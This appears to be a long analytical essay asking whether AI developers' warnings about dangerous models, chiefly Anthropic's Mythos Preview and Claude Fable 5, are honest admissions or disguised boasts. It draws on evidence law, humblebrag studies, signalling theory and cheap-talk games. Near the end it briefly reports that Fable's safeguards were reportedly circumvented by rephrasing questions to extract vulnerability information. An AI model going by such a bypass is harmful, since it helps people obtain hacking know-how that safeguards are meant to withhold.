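Hearsay is a statement made outside court that a lawyer offers in court as proof that what it asserts is true. American judges usually exclude it because nobody can cross-examine the absent speaker. Rule 804(b)(3) of the Federal Rules of Evidence makes an exception if the speaker is unavailable to testify and the statement was so damaging to his money, legal claims or liberty that a reasonable person would have made it only if he believed it was true. In a criminal case, a statement that exposes the speaker to prosecution also needs corroboration, because people sometimes confess to things they haven't done.

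*Williamson v. United States* (1994) concerned a confession by Reginald Harris, who was driving a car in which police found 19 kilograms of cocaine. Harris admitted transporting the cocaine but said it belonged to Fredel Williamson. He later refused to testify, and prosecutors used his whole account against Williamson. The Supreme Court ruled that the hearsay exception for statements against interest covers only the parts of a statement that damage the speaker. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor pointed out that mixing falsehood with truth is an effective way to lie, especially when the truth is persuasive because it hurts the person telling it. Harris might have hoped for lighter treatment if he named a more important culprit.

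A listener can apply the same test to the sentence "our model is dangerous because it is so capable".

O'Connor allowed that an innocent-looking phrase can be damaging in context. "Our model" could be such a phrase, because someone suing over an injury would have to prove whose model caused it.

The claim of danger is the most damaging part of the statement because it gives cautious customers a reason to go elsewhere and would help a plaintiff show that the company knew about the hazard. But companies also sometimes issue warnings to protect themselves. A manufacturer that fails to mention a known hazard can be liable for the resulting injuries, which is one reason ladders come with warning labels. A warning that names no particular harm also exposes the company to less risk than one that does.

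When a company says its model is dangerous because it is so capable, the explanation would fail the test for a statement against interest. A model can also be dangerous because its developer tested it too little or secured it poorly, so the company is admitting to a problem while giving the most flattering explanation for it. Harris did something similar when he admitted to carrying the drugs but named someone else as their owner.

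"It is so capable" is a boast, and the word "so" makes it vague. Under the Court's reasoning, a listener should give some extra weight to the statement that the model is dangerous and treat the rest as ordinary sales talk.

Setting aside the flattering parts of a press release is a useful way to read it, but this works only when the flattering and damaging parts are worded separately. Anthropic's researchers reported that Mythos Preview had produced 181 working exploits for flaws in Firefox. That statement describes a hazard and an ability in the same words, so readers can't set aside the flattering part without also losing the damaging one.

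### When the flaw is also the merit

The main objection to the second premise is that a developer who warns about a dangerous skill may be boasting about it, because danger and power in an AI model can be the same property. The skill that lets Mythos Preview break into an operating system also lets the system's owner find the security hole first, and Anthropic's launch partners joined the project for access to that skill. By contrast, a seller who admits to a slipping gearbox has nothing to gain from being believed, because nobody wants one.

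A warning is a statement against a company's interest only if being believed leaves the company worse off overall. Suppose that 100 potential customers believe a company's warning. Ten decide that the product is too risky, while 25 who had been undecided sign up because they want a model that powerful. The company has gained 15 customers. A weak developer would want that gain too, so the loss of ten customers is no reason to think the warning true. If the company had lost 25 customers and gained ten, the warning would have been against its interest. A company can usually estimate these figures much better than its audience can.

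*When Small Means Comfortable* (2003) tested advertisements that admitted a drawback logically connected to an advantage, such as a lack of space that suggests a cosy atmosphere. As in other studies, admitting the drawback made the advertiser more credible. The connection also led people to think better of the related advantage, especially if they had enough time to consider the message. But the researchers found that people's attitudes to the product changed because they inferred the advantage from the drawback, not because they found the advertiser more credible.

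If listeners respond to AI warnings in the same way, a warning can improve their opinion of a model without making them trust its developer. They hear that the model can break into computers and conclude for themselves that it must be good at programming. This would support the critics' claim that warnings advertise, but their fifth premise, that danger implies capability, would explain most of the effect, and their second would explain little.

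Readers have little reason, however, to doubt an advertiser who says a room is small, since they could see it for themselves on a visit, but they have good reason to doubt a company that says its software can defeat every major operating system. Someone who rejects that claim will not infer anything from it. Credibility may therefore matter more for an extraordinary danger than for a small room, in which case the argument would still need the second premise.

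### Boasts disguised as complaints

People also boast by complaining, though often badly. *Humblebragging* (Sezer, Gino and Norton, 2017) reports nine studies of remarks that hide a boast behind a complaint or a show of modesty. In a sample of 646 Americans, 70% could recall an example from someone they knew, and about three in five of those examples were complaints.

One of the studies measured people's behavior as well as their opinions. A woman working for the researchers approached 113 students in coffee shops and asked them to sign a petition for a student-run food truck. She asked about their summer plans and then mentioned hers. She told some students that she had landed her dream internship and won funding to travel to Paris. She told others the same news, then complained about how hard it was to choose between the two. About 86% of the first group signed, compared with 65% of the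 second.

In another study, 403 people read statements and rated the writers on seven-point scales. Some read real Twitter posts that disguised a boast, such as a complaint that attending both Emmy award ceremonies meant finding two dresses. Others read plain versions, such as "I am going to both Emmy awards". The plain boasters scored 4.56 for competence and the disguised boasters 3.93. Readers thought both groups were bragging to about the same degree, so the disguise did not hide the boast.

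Sezer and colleagues attribute the difference to insincerity. People who boasted openly scored 4.31 on a combined measure of sincerity and credibility, against 3.64 for those who disguised their boasts. When the researchers accounted for these scores, the gap in competence ratings almost disappeared. That fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, since readers who disliked someone may have rated him lower on every scale.

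A third study took one remark apart. Each of 301 people read either the whole of it, only the boast or only the complaint.

| Statement | Liking | Competence | Sincerity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I am so bored." | 3.41 | 3.64 | 4.29 |
| "People mistake me for a model." | 3.04 | 3.41 | 3.20 |
| "I am so bored of people mistaking me for a model." | 2.36 | 2.94 | 2.64 |

The combined remark did worst on every measure. The plain complaint seemed much more sincere than the plain boast, and the person making it seemed at least as competent, even though being bored is not an achievement. "Our model is dangerous because it is so capable" has the same form as the combined remark. If the results carry over, a developer that wants people to trust it should report the danger without adding that the model's capability is the cause. The *Williamson* test would also remove that explanation.

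Harvard University revoked the tenure of Francesca Gino, a co-author of the nine studies, in 2025 over alleged misconduct in other research, which she denies. On Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's collaborators report who handled the data in their joint papers, Ovul Sezer and Michael Norton both state that Gino did not collect the data for any of the nine studies. Sezer adds that Gino did not analyse it either. Their statements remove the most obvious reason to doubt the findings, but they do not show that the findings replicate.

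The studies are good evidence that disguised boasting damages the speaker's reputation, but weaker evidence that it fails to convince people of the boast. In the study of Twitter posts, the researchers asked readers how likeable, competent and credible each author seemed, but not whether they believed the fact in the post. A reader may find the woman with two dresses annoying and still conclude that she is going to both ceremonies.

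When people boast about themselves, listeners who dislike them easily form a low opinion of their abilities too. An AI company is talking about a product, so it can lose credibility by issuing a warning and still gain a reputation for powerful models. Customers might decide that Anthropic is manipulative and that Mythos Preview is extremely good at finding software flaws, and then buy access to it anyway.

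These experiments concern individual people and consumer goods, and nobody in them had private test results to disclose. A direct test of the premise would give several groups the same facts about an AI model. One group would also read a boast, another a warning, and a third a warning with every reference to capability removed. Participants would predict how well the model would do on particular tasks and say separately how much they trusted the developer. Without the question about trust, a researcher couldn't tell whether a warning made the model seem more capable because participants trusted the developer more or because they inferred that a dangerous model must be powerful.

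### Admission or disguised boast

Listeners can interpret the same warning in opposite ways. Thomas Friedman took Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview as alarming news about what AI could do, while Sam Altman described the launch as fear-based marketing. The research suggests several factors that may affect how a listener interprets such a warning.

A warning is most likely to sound like an admission when the danger is of no use to customers. If a developer reports that its model sometimes reveals one customer's private data to another, nobody will suspect it of showing off. That suspicion is natural if a developer reports that its model could design a new virus, because this ability is closer to a scientific talent. The privacy warning is more clearly against the developer's interest, but it doesn't advertise the model. This is a problem for the critics' argument, because the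 warnings that best fit its second premise tend to provide the least evidence of capability.

It also matters whether the speaker was asked. Sezer and colleagues cite earlier research in which people judged self-praise more kindly when it answered a question. A chief executive who describes an alarming test result at a legislator's request did not choose the subject, so listeners have less reason to question the motive than if the same result led a product announcement. Anthropic volunteered its warning about Mythos Preview and published it with benchmark scores, prices and a list of famous partners. But it had a practical reason to speak, since the owners of vulnerable software needed to know they had repairs to make.

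Listeners can also check whether the speaker has lost something hard to recover. Jacob Coxon gave up his job at Anthropic when he issued his warning, which is closer to Johnston giving up his scholarship than to anything in a television commercial. This is good evidence that Coxon was sincere, although he could still be wrong. A company that issues a warning and then sells the remedy gives listeners less reason to think it has sacrificed anything, which was the point of Altman's joke about the bomb shelter.

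A statement against interest is persuasive partly because listeners didn't expect it. By 2026 Anthropic had issued many warnings, and some customers presumably chose it because it seemed more careful than its competitors. It may therefore lose more by stopping its warnings than by continuing them. Listeners would expect another warning anyway, so they would learn little from it about the company's sincerity. They would learn more if Anthropic announced that a model it had feared would be dangerous was actually too weak to do much harm.

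## What a warning costs an honest and a dishonest developer

A sacrifice is informative only if it would be harder for a dishonest speaker to make than for an honest one. If a warning costs strong and weak developers the same amount, and both expect to gain more than that from it, both will issue it and the audience will learn nothing. Rob Wiblin's remark that withholding Claude Mythos Preview was a costly decision and the third premise of the critics' argument both appeal instead to the common belief that anyone who makes a sacrifice for a claim must mean it.

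### Spence's rule

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, worked out this rule for education. In his main example, an employer can't tell able applicants from less able ones before hiring them, and it pays people what it expects them to produce. A less able worker produces 1 and an able worker produces 2. Education doesn't make anyone more productive in the example. It takes money, time and effort, but able people find it easier, so an amount of education *y* costs a less able person *y* and an able person only *y*/2.

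Suppose the employer offers a wage of 2 to applicants with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. An able applicant who studies pays 0.75 and keeps 1.25, more than the 1 she would earn otherwise. A less able applicant would pay 1.5 and keep 0.5, so he takes the lower wage. The employer later finds that everyone with the education produces 2, and has no reason to change the offer. Any requirement between 1 and 2 works the same way. Below 1, the less able would study too, and above 2, nobody would.

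If education cost everyone 0.75 instead, the less able would also gain by studying. The employer could then no longer tell the two groups apart, even though the able would give up as much as before.

A bigger sacrifice isn't necessarily more informative. Raising the requirement from 1.2 units to 1.8 would make able applicants sacrifice more without giving the employer any new information. Able applicants may even be better off without the signal. If half of all applicants are able and nobody can study, the employer pays everyone the average of 1.5, which is more than the 1.25 an able applicant keeps when the requirement is 1.5 units.

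Spence also noted that a signal can reveal one ability and not another, because people with different abilities find different things easy. Anthropic promised its Mythos partners $100 million in usage credits and, according to VibecodeHQ's *Anthropic Just Launched Project Glasswing With Claude Mythos*, another $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The spending is better evidence of wealth than of a strong model, because a rich company could spend as much even if its model were mediocre, and a poor company with an excellent model could not.

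### Making a false warning expensive

The same rule applies to danger warnings. Suppose a developer gains 100 if people believe it is strong, whether or not it is, and 0 if it stays silent.

In the simplest case, a warning costs either kind of developer 60, perhaps in lost sales to nervous customers. A warning brings in 100, so each is 40 better off issuing one, and both do. Both sacrifices are real, but they are identical, so listeners cannot tell which company has the better model. If listeners realise this, they may value each company according to the 30% chance that a developer is strong, the starting figure in the earlier example. A warning would then bring in 30 and cost 60, so neither developer would issue one, and listeners still couldn't tell them apart.

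Now suppose that a weak developer's exposure risk, the chance that outsiders expose its false warning, is one half. If exposed, it doesn't gain the 100 and loses another 40, for example through a fine or the loss of existing customers. Since it also pays 60 up front, it ends up with −60 + 50 − 20 = −30 on average, so it stays silent. The strong developer has made no false claim for outsiders to expose, and still gains 40. A warning now identifies the strong developer, even though the upfront cost is the same for both.

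The upfront cost is unnecessary. With a penalty of 120 alone, the weak developer would expect to gain 50 and lose 60 by warning, a net loss of 10, so it stays silent. The strong developer gains the full 100 and pays nothing.

| Upfront cost | Exposure risk if weak | Penalty | Strong developer's gain | Weak developer's expected gain | Who warns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0% | none | 40 | 40 | Both |
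| 60 | 50% | 40 | 40 | −30 | Strong only |
| 0 | 50% | 120 | 100 | −10 | Strong only |
| 0 | 40% | 120 | 100 | 12 | Both |

The last row shows that the result can be fragile. With no upfront cost and a penalty of 120, a weak developer stays silent only if its risk of exposure is above about 45%. At 40%, it expects to gain 12 from a warning, so it warns too. Mistakes by outsiders matter less. If they wrongly expose a strong developer one time in ten, the developer still expects to gain 90 − 12 = 78.

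The penalty also has to grow with the reward. If being thought strong were worth 1,000 instead of 100, a weak developer with an even chance of exposure and a penalty of 120 would expect to gain 440. Patell and Guest (2026) describe the same difficulty between countries. *Demonstrating Restraint* asks how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. A government that secretly planned to do so might accept almost any ordinary sacrifice to appear peaceful, because it would gain so much by waiting. A developer trying to raise tens of billions of dollars is in a milder version of that position, so a fine that would deter a seller of kitchen appliances may not deter it.

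Outsiders can't easily tell whether a penalty is working, because nobody is penalized if it deters every weak developer or if no one checks.

### Peacocks and wasps

Biologists have argued for decades about whether honest signals must be costly. Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975 that a peacock's tail impresses females because it is a burden, so a male that survives with one must be in good condition. Many biologists doubted this idea, known as the handicap principle, until 1990, when Alan Grafen published a mathematical model in which costly signals stayed honest. But the model assumed that a larger ornament is a greater burden to a male in poor condition than to one in good condition, which is essentially Spence's rule.

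In 2001, Michael Lachmann, Szabolcs Számadó and Carl Bergstrom argued that honest animals may lose little or nothing by signaling, as long as lying would do them serious harm. Dustin Penn and Számadó went further in 2020, calling the handicap principle an "erroneous hypothesis" in the title of a review. They argued that Grafen had not vindicated Zahavi, and that signals stay honest because animals in different condition face different trade-offs, not because the signals are wasteful.

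In paper wasps, for example, the black markings on some females' faces indicate how well they fight, though the pigment itself seems to be only a small burden. Elizabeth Tibbetts and James Dale reported in 2004 that they had altered some wasps' markings with paint and staged contests between strangers. Winners punished losers with altered markings more aggressively than losers with accurate ones.

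A developer's warning can work like the wasp's markings. It can be credible without harming the developer who issues it, as long as a developer with a weak model would probably suffer for issuing the same warning. Whether this makes it a costly signal depends partly on how the term is defined. *Signalling (economics)*, an encyclopedia entry, counts possible penalties among a signal's costs. But someone who looks only for visible sacrifice will overlook this kind of cost, because an honest developer never suffers the penalty.

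### Which costs hurt a weak developer more

A company that issues a warning may have to delay a release, build safeguards, submit to scrutiny and face lawsuits. Not all of these burdens are heavier for a weak developer.

The most visible cost of a warning, lost sales from a delayed release, tends to be higher for a strong developer because customers would have paid more for its model. Suppose withholding a model costs a strong developer 80 in sales and a weak one 10. If listeners take withholding as a sign of strength, and being thought strong is worth 100, the strong developer gains 20 by withholding and the weak one gains 90. If the delay cost the strong developer 120 instead, it would release its model while the weak one still withheld, and listeners would mistake the weak developer for the strong one.

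Audiences can know that a company is giving up a fortune by withholding a model only if they already know that the model is extraordinary. They can easily make the mistake of inferring the model's quality from the supposed sacrifice. In its technical report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic attributed its decision not to release the model generally to a "large increase in capabilities". The test results in the report are evidence of that increase. The decision adds little to them, because a company with an ordinary model could have announced the same one and kept customers from finding out that the model was ordinary.

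Safeguards probably cost a strong developer more as well. If a model can break into computers, its developer needs filters that stop attackers without blocking the many legitimate customers who work on security. A weak developer can put a crude filter on a model that couldn't do much harm and describe it in the same words a strong developer would use.

Some safeguards also benefit the company that adopts them. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it began keeping all users' data for 30 days and said this was for safety. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* points out that such data would be very valuable for improving models, although Anthropic said it would not train on it. The company also planned to secretly make Fable less useful to people building advanced language models, some of whom would be its competitors. It dropped the secrecy and said it would tell users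 when it handed their requests to an older model. Anthropic may have believed in the safety reasons for both measures, but because they could also help it compete, they are weak evidence that it sacrificed anything.

Scrutiny is the burden most likely to separate strong developers from weak ones. Independent testers may take up a strong developer's time and learn some of its secrets, but with enough access they can disprove a weak developer's claim. Government scrutiny can instead hurt strong developers more, because officials have more reason to restrict a model they believe is powerful.

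Victims could cite a developer's warning in court. This is mainly a risk for strong developers, because a weak model is less likely to help anyone cause the harm. Investors could sue a weak developer for exaggerating its model's capabilities, especially if the warning is specific.

### Sincerity is easier to show than strength

People who write about costly signals in AI often focus more on a sender's intentions than on the quality of its technology. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, published an early study of this kind, *Decoding Intentions*, in October 2023. Anthropic had released its first Claude chatbot only that year, and the companies the study analyzes had much less revenue to lose than they do now.

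CSET defined a costly signal as a statement or action that would hurt the sender politically, reputationally or financially if it broke its word. It described four kinds, which Patell and Guest trace to the political scientist Kai Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*. A sender can tie its hands by making a public promise that would be embarrassing to break. It can pay a sunk cost at the start, for example by building a testing facility. It can accept an instalment cost, which it pays later, for example by letting others keep verifying its systems. Or it can pay a reducible cost, which it may recover over time depending on what it does. CSET's example is investment in AI models whose workings people can interpret.

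CSET compared how two AI companies tried to show a commitment to safety. OpenAI published a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, alongside GPT-4. Anthropic held back Claude until another company released a similarly capable product. CSET treated the delay as an instalment cost because Anthropic gave up potential revenue. It argued that the delay made Anthropic's commitment more credible, and it considered the system card a less successful signal.

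That reasoning applies better to intentions than to capability. A company that cares about safety is more willing to give up revenue for it, because it gets something it values in return. Spence's rule can therefore hold for signals of concern about safety even when it fails for signals of a model's capability. Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude was some evidence that the company wanted to avoid a race, but very little evidence that Claude was capable.

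Even as evidence of intentions, a sacrifice can become out of date. In standard signalling models the sender doesn't change, and Patell and Guest object that governments replace their leaders and leaders change their minds. The same is true of companies. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development or delay new models if its safety measures fell behind. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that holding back alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if competitors carried on. Anyone who had treated the promise as binding learned that Anthropic could withdraw it. Yet two months later Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, when the promise no longer required it to. This was arguably better evidence of what it wanted than keeping the promise would have been.

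### Nine weeks between Mythos and Fable

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April but did not release Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, until nine weeks later, on 9 June.

*Dario's Weird Race to the Top* (Bau, 2026) argues that Anthropic made a real sacrifice by delaying Mythos. When OpenAI held back its language model GPT-2 in 2019, Bau thought the gesture "felt like theater" because the company had nothing at stake. By April 2026, companies were earning large and fast-growing sums from AI agents that write code, and Anthropic was competing fiercely with OpenAI for that business. Amodei later said that withholding Mythos had hurt Anthropic commercially.

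A delay can be especially expensive for an AI developer because its lead doesn't last. Willison (2026) quotes the policy writer Dean Ball, who argued in June that developers recover a significant part of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up. On 2 June, Anthropic said it expected many others to have models of Mythos's class within six to 12 months (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Counted from 7 April, that is a lead of about 34 to 60 weeks, so a nine-week delay used up 15% to 26% of it. Anthropic's lead over its closest competitor was shorter, since OpenAI reportedly gave a limited group of customers a similar model in April. But OpenAI restricted its model too, so Anthropic probably lost fewer customers to it.

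Another, less flattering explanation for the delay is that Anthropic lacked the computing power for a general release. Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* argues that the company was already struggling to serve its customers, some of whom were complaining that Claude had got worse. Many subscribers pay a fixed fee however much they use, so giving them Mythos would have worsened the shortage without bringing in much more money. The limited release also made it harder for competitors to train cheaper models on Mythos's answers. Anthropic had accused three Chinese developers of training models on Claude's answers, which they collected through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

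A shortage of computing power would greatly reduce the cost of withholding Mythos. Mythos was priced at about five times as much as an Opus model. Suppose it also needed five times as much computing power for the same amount of text. Each chip would then earn the same revenue with either model, and a company with no spare chips would lose no revenue by withholding Mythos. People outside Anthropic don't know the real running costs, so they can't tell how accurate this assumption is. Stratechery did not conclude that the danger was invented, and it supported letting defenders use Mythos first. A company can withhold a model for both safety and business reasons, but an audience that knows about the business reason should be less impressed by the sacrifice.

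The way the delay ended also raises doubts. On 2 June, Anthropic said that a general release would need "highly robust safeguards" that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. A week later, it announced that it had made Fable safe for general use. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly the company's position had changed. Anthropic may have finished the work that week, or it may have settled for weaker safeguards than its earlier statement implied. Soon after the release, someone reportedly found a way around the safeguards, although Anthropic said the technique had uncovered only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

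The short delay makes the sacrifice look smaller, but it reassures a listener who wants to know whether the model was strong. A company that had exaggerated would want to withhold its model indefinitely, because customers would discover the exaggeration once they could use it. Releasing Fable let customers test its general ability, although its safeguards restricted the hacking skills that Anthropic had warned about. Stratechery, which is sympathetic to people who call Anthropic's warnings scaremongering, reported that Fable made other models "feel small and dumb".

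Listeners in April knew only part of this. Willison quotes Anthropic as saying then that it eventually wanted its users to have models of Mythos's class. Customers would therefore expect to try such a model one day, which put Anthropic at some risk of being exposed if it had exaggerated. A release date would have made that risk clearer and given listeners a better reason to believe the company.

### Why many companies play the danger down

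A common objection to the critics' argument is that companies don't behave as though it were true. If warnings were easy and effective advertising, every large AI company would issue them, just as nearly every company boasts. But many technology executives have played down the danger. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was asked in 2016 whether fears of an AI takeover were valid or hysterical, and answered "more hysterical". Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea "overhyped" in 2018. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told WIRED in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving, or arriving fast. In The New Yorker later that year, Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train large AI models, compared the technology to a microwave oven.

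By late 2024, Elon Musk was the only current head of a very large technology company to have said explicitly that AI could threaten humanity's existence. Some who had issued warnings sounded more cheerful. In his September 2024 essay on the future of AI, Altman named only changes to the labour market as a downside. Amodei published a long essay on AI's benefits in October 2024, when Anthropic was reportedly raising money. If frightening investors were a reliable way to raise funds, he would probably have emphasized the dangers then.

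This is good evidence against the claim that any AI company can profit from a warning and lose little by it, but weaker evidence against the claim that warnings advertise for some companies. Nvidia sells chips to competing developers, so it doesn't need anyone to believe that one of them has the best model. Microsoft and Amazon have large existing businesses that new regulation could harm. When Zuckerberg met Musk in 2014, he reportedly worried that talk of dangerous AI would give lawmakers the wrong impression of companies like his. Meta later let anyone download many of its models, which would be hard to defend if it also called them dangerous. A warning may bring larger benefits to a young company like Anthropic. Stratechery argues that Anthropic attracts researchers by offering them the chance to build something immensely powerful while being the people who take its dangers seriously.

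Signalling theory suggests that the silence of some companies makes other companies' warnings more informative, provided that the silent ones tend to have weaker models. This was roughly the pattern in 2023 and 2024. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which had the leading models, had all said that AI could cause human extinction, while Meta and the French developer Mistral made no such claims.

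But this pattern comes from only five companies and may have nothing to do with the cost of a warning. Altman and Amodei were worried about AI before they had models to sell. People who believed early on that AI would become extremely powerful had reason both to warn about it and to start building it before others did. That belief could explain why they had the best models and why they found them frightening.

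The evidence from 2026 is also mixed. Meta released a new model, Muse Spark, in the same week that Anthropic announced Mythos. In the announcement, which Stratechery quotes, Meta claimed "competitive performance" on several kinds of task and admitted that the model lagged in coding and long projects. Stratechery judged that Muse Spark was not among the best models. Meta's modest boast fits Spence's rule for a weaker developer that fears exposure, but a company with no alarming test results would have had nothing to warn about. OpenAI responded to Mythos by telling investors that it was adding computing power faster than Anthropic, and Altman mocked Anthropic's warning. Yet OpenAI, like Anthropic, restricted access to its own comparable model.

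Amodei had returned to grim forecasts by then, putting the chance of civilisational collapse at 10% to 25% in a 2026 interview. But when Anthropic put Fable on sale to everyone in June, its announcement began with the safeguards and then praised the model's benchmark scores and its skill at software engineering, scientific research and other work. The company may have thought a boast would sell Fable better than a warning, or may have believed the safeguards had dealt with most of the danger.

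## One warning heard by investors and regulators

Fear of exposure can stop a weak developer from issuing a false warning. Even when nobody can expose it, a weak developer might keep quiet if both investors and regulators would hear the warning. Investors like to hear that a company has an extremely powerful model, but regulators may decide to restrict it. A company that exaggerates in public gets both reactions, and for a weak company the investment may not be worth the restrictions.

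Suppose a strong developer gains 100 from investors if they think it is strong, while a weak one gains only 50 because it cannot keep up the impression for long. Regulators who think a developer is strong impose rules that cost it 60, whether or not it is. A developer that both audiences think is weak gains and loses nothing. Making a claim costs nothing, and nobody can check whether it is true.

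In a private meeting with investors, the weak developer would claim to be strong, since it would gain 50 if they believed it. Investors know this, so they ignore such claims. Regulators likewise ignore private claims that a model is ordinary, because the strong developer would say the same about its own model to save 60.

Suppose both audiences hear the same statement and would believe it. Claiming to be strong gives the strong developer 100 − 60 = 40 and the weak one 50 − 60 = −10. Only the strong developer makes the claim, so investors and regulators can both trust a statement that each would have ignored if told privately.

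This works only while regulation costs between 50 and 100. If it cost 40, the weak developer would gain 10 by claiming strength, so both kinds would do it. If it cost 110, the strong developer would lose 10, so neither would. Facing two opposed audiences also keeps developers honest only if strong and weak ones weigh those audiences differently. If investors' confidence were worth 100 to both kinds, any regulation that deterred the weak developer would deter the strong one too.

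The same arithmetic applies to a boast that alarms regulators, which would bring the same rules and deserve the same belief. A warning is more credible than a boast only if regulators act on claims of danger and treat claims of capability as sales talk. That is plausible, since an official responsible for preventing cyberattacks has more reason to act on "our model can break into every major operating system" than on "our most capable model yet". The warning would lose this advantage if officials worked out for themselves that a capable model could be dangerous.

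### Discipline and subversion

The example is a version of the model in Farrell and Gibbons's *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (1989). A speaker knows which of two situations is true, and each of two listeners then chooses between two actions. Let *v* be what the speaker gains if the first listener acts on the truth instead of the opposite, and *w* the same for the second. The speaker can be honest with one listener in private if the gain from that listener is positive in both situations, and can be honest in public if *v* + *w* is at least zero in both. For the strong developer, *v* is 100 with investors and *w* is −60 with regulators, so *v* + *w* is 40. For the weak developer, *v* is −50 and *w* is 60, so *v* + *w* is 10.

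Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline, because the speaker would deceive either listener alone but not both together. One of their examples is a firm that wants bond raters to think it is profitable and its union to think it isn't. The result depends on the figures used.

| Case | Strong developer's gain from investors | Weak developer's gain from investors | Cost of regulation | Strong developer's net gain from claiming strength | Weak developer's net gain | Credible in private to | Credible in public |
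|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual discipline | 100 | 50 | 60 | 40 | −10 | Neither | Yes |
| One-sided discipline | 100 | −40 | 60 | 40 | −100 | Investors | Yes |
| Subversion | 100 | −40 | 130 | −30 | −170 | Investors | No |
| No communication | 100 | 50 | 40 | 60 | 10 | Neither | No |

The −40 means that a weak developer would lose by fooling investors, perhaps because they would soon find out and withdraw on bad terms. It would therefore be honest with them even in private. In one-sided discipline, this honesty lets regulators trust what the company says in front of its investors, though they couldn't trust a private assurance. In subversion, regulation is so expensive that the strong developer won't admit its strength in public, so investors lose information they could have had in private. Farrell and Gibbons mention letters of recommendation, whose writers may be less candid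 if the subject will read them.

In this model, a speaker who would be honest with each listener separately would also be honest with both together, because the gains from honesty with each add up to a positive total. McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, found that this result can fail when there are three kinds of speaker. The speaker may then be able to inform listeners privately but unable to make any credible public statement. Real developers come in many more than two kinds, so the result may not hold for them.

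A speaker may also prefer to say nothing to anyone. Farrell and Gibbons describe a boss who can promote one of two candidates, each of whom will stay with the firm if she has an even chance of promotion. The boss can keep both by not saying who will get it. An AI developer could be in a similar position if investors would fund it on a 30% chance that it is strong, while regulators would wait for clearer evidence. A strong developer would then get 100 by being vague and 40 by being clear. Grand but vague talk about the power of AI might therefore suit it, whereas a warning as specific as the one about Claude Mythos Preview gives up that advantage.

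### Investors and competitors

*Self-Enforcing Voluntary Disclosures* (Gigler, 1994) considers a competitor in place of the example's regulators. A firm that is raising money knows how much demand there will be for its product. It wants investors to expect high demand, so that they accept a smaller share of the firm for their money. But it wants its competitor to expect low demand and produce less.

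A simplified case with two possible levels of demand uses formulas from *Self-Enforcing Voluntary Disclosures (Gigler ’94)*, Raghunandan's (2015) lecture slides on the model. The price is the demand level minus the two firms' total output, and production costs nothing. A competitor that believes the demand level is *t* produces *t*/3. The firm then chooses its most profitable output and earns (*d* − *t*/3)²/4, where *d* is the true demand level. The firm needs to raise 4 from investors.

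| True demand | Demand the firm announces | Firm's profit | Share investors take | What existing owners keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 16 | 25% | 12 |
| 12 | 9 | 20.25 | 44% | 11.25 |
| 9 | 9 | 9 | 44% | 5 |
| 9 | 12 | 6.25 | 25% | 4.69 |

The owners do better by telling the truth, whether demand is high or low. If demand is high, playing it down raises profit, but investors who expect a profit of only 9 want four ninths of the firm in return for investing 4. If demand is low, exaggerating it gets better terms from investors but leads the competitor to produce more.

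The firm reports demand truthfully only if it needs to raise between 3.4 and about 4.5. A firm that needs less will understate high demand because it cares mainly about its competitor, while one that needs more cares mainly about investors and will exaggerate low demand. In Gigler's full model, demand can take any level within a range, and even a public statement then reveals only the band in which demand falls, as in Crawford and Sobel's model.

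Economists had usually treated harm from competitors as a reason for firms to reveal less. Gigler showed that this harm can lead firms to reveal more, because it makes their good news believable. *Disclosure-Disciplining Mechanisms* (Evans and Sridharan, 2002) reached a similar conclusion but added that a very strong competitive threat can make a firm understate its true condition.

AI developers have to worry about competitors as well as regulators, because rivals who hear a warning about a new skill learn that someone has managed to build it. But a developer trying to raise tens of billions of dollars needs so much from investors that the threat from competitors or regulators would have to be very large to keep it honest.

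### A test with students

Battaglini and Makarov (2010), in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, tested Farrell and Gibbons's cases on 48 Princeton students, who played for money. One player, the speaker, learned whether the state was heads or tails and sent a message about it, which could be false. In two of the games, the speaker faced one listener and had a reason to mislead her. Speakers told the truth 43% of the time in one game and 63% in the other, while a message unrelated to the state would be true half the time. When Battaglini and Makarov combined the two games, so that both listeners heard the same message, speakers told the truth 94% of the time.

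Listeners did worse under one-sided discipline. Speakers in that game were truthful 92% of the time because of the listener they did not want to deceive, but the other listener acted on their message only 17% of the time. Battaglini and Makarov suggest that listeners in this position thought about their own conflict with the speaker and overlooked the other listener. A regulator who considers only why a company might mislead regulators could make the same mistake and dismiss a statement that the company would not dare to fake in front of investors.

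But the students could see everyone's payoffs on a screen. Nobody outside Anthropic knows what regulation would cost the company, and Anthropic itself may have only a rough idea.

### If regulators do not react

A developer weighs the expected cost of regulation, which is below the 60 in the example if regulators might not act. With a 50% chance of action, the expected cost is 30, and the weak developer gains 20 by claiming strength. Regulators would deter that claim only if they were more than about 83% likely to act. If the rules cost 90, a likelihood above about 56% would be enough.

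A developer can ignore the cost of regulation if regulators will never act, or if they will impose the same rules whatever it says. In either case, a claim of strength is worth 100 to a strong developer and 50 to a weak one, so both make it and the audience learns nothing from it.

In June 2026, the US government imposed an export control on Claude Fable 5 within about a week of the model's release. Fortune (2026) cites reports that Amazon researchers had got Fable to reveal information about software vulnerabilities just by rephrasing a question, and that Amazon took this to the White House. Officials were therefore apparently reacting to an outsider's discovery, which makes the export control weaker evidence that a developer's own warning leads to regulation. Anthropic's warning in April may still have made them more willing to listen.

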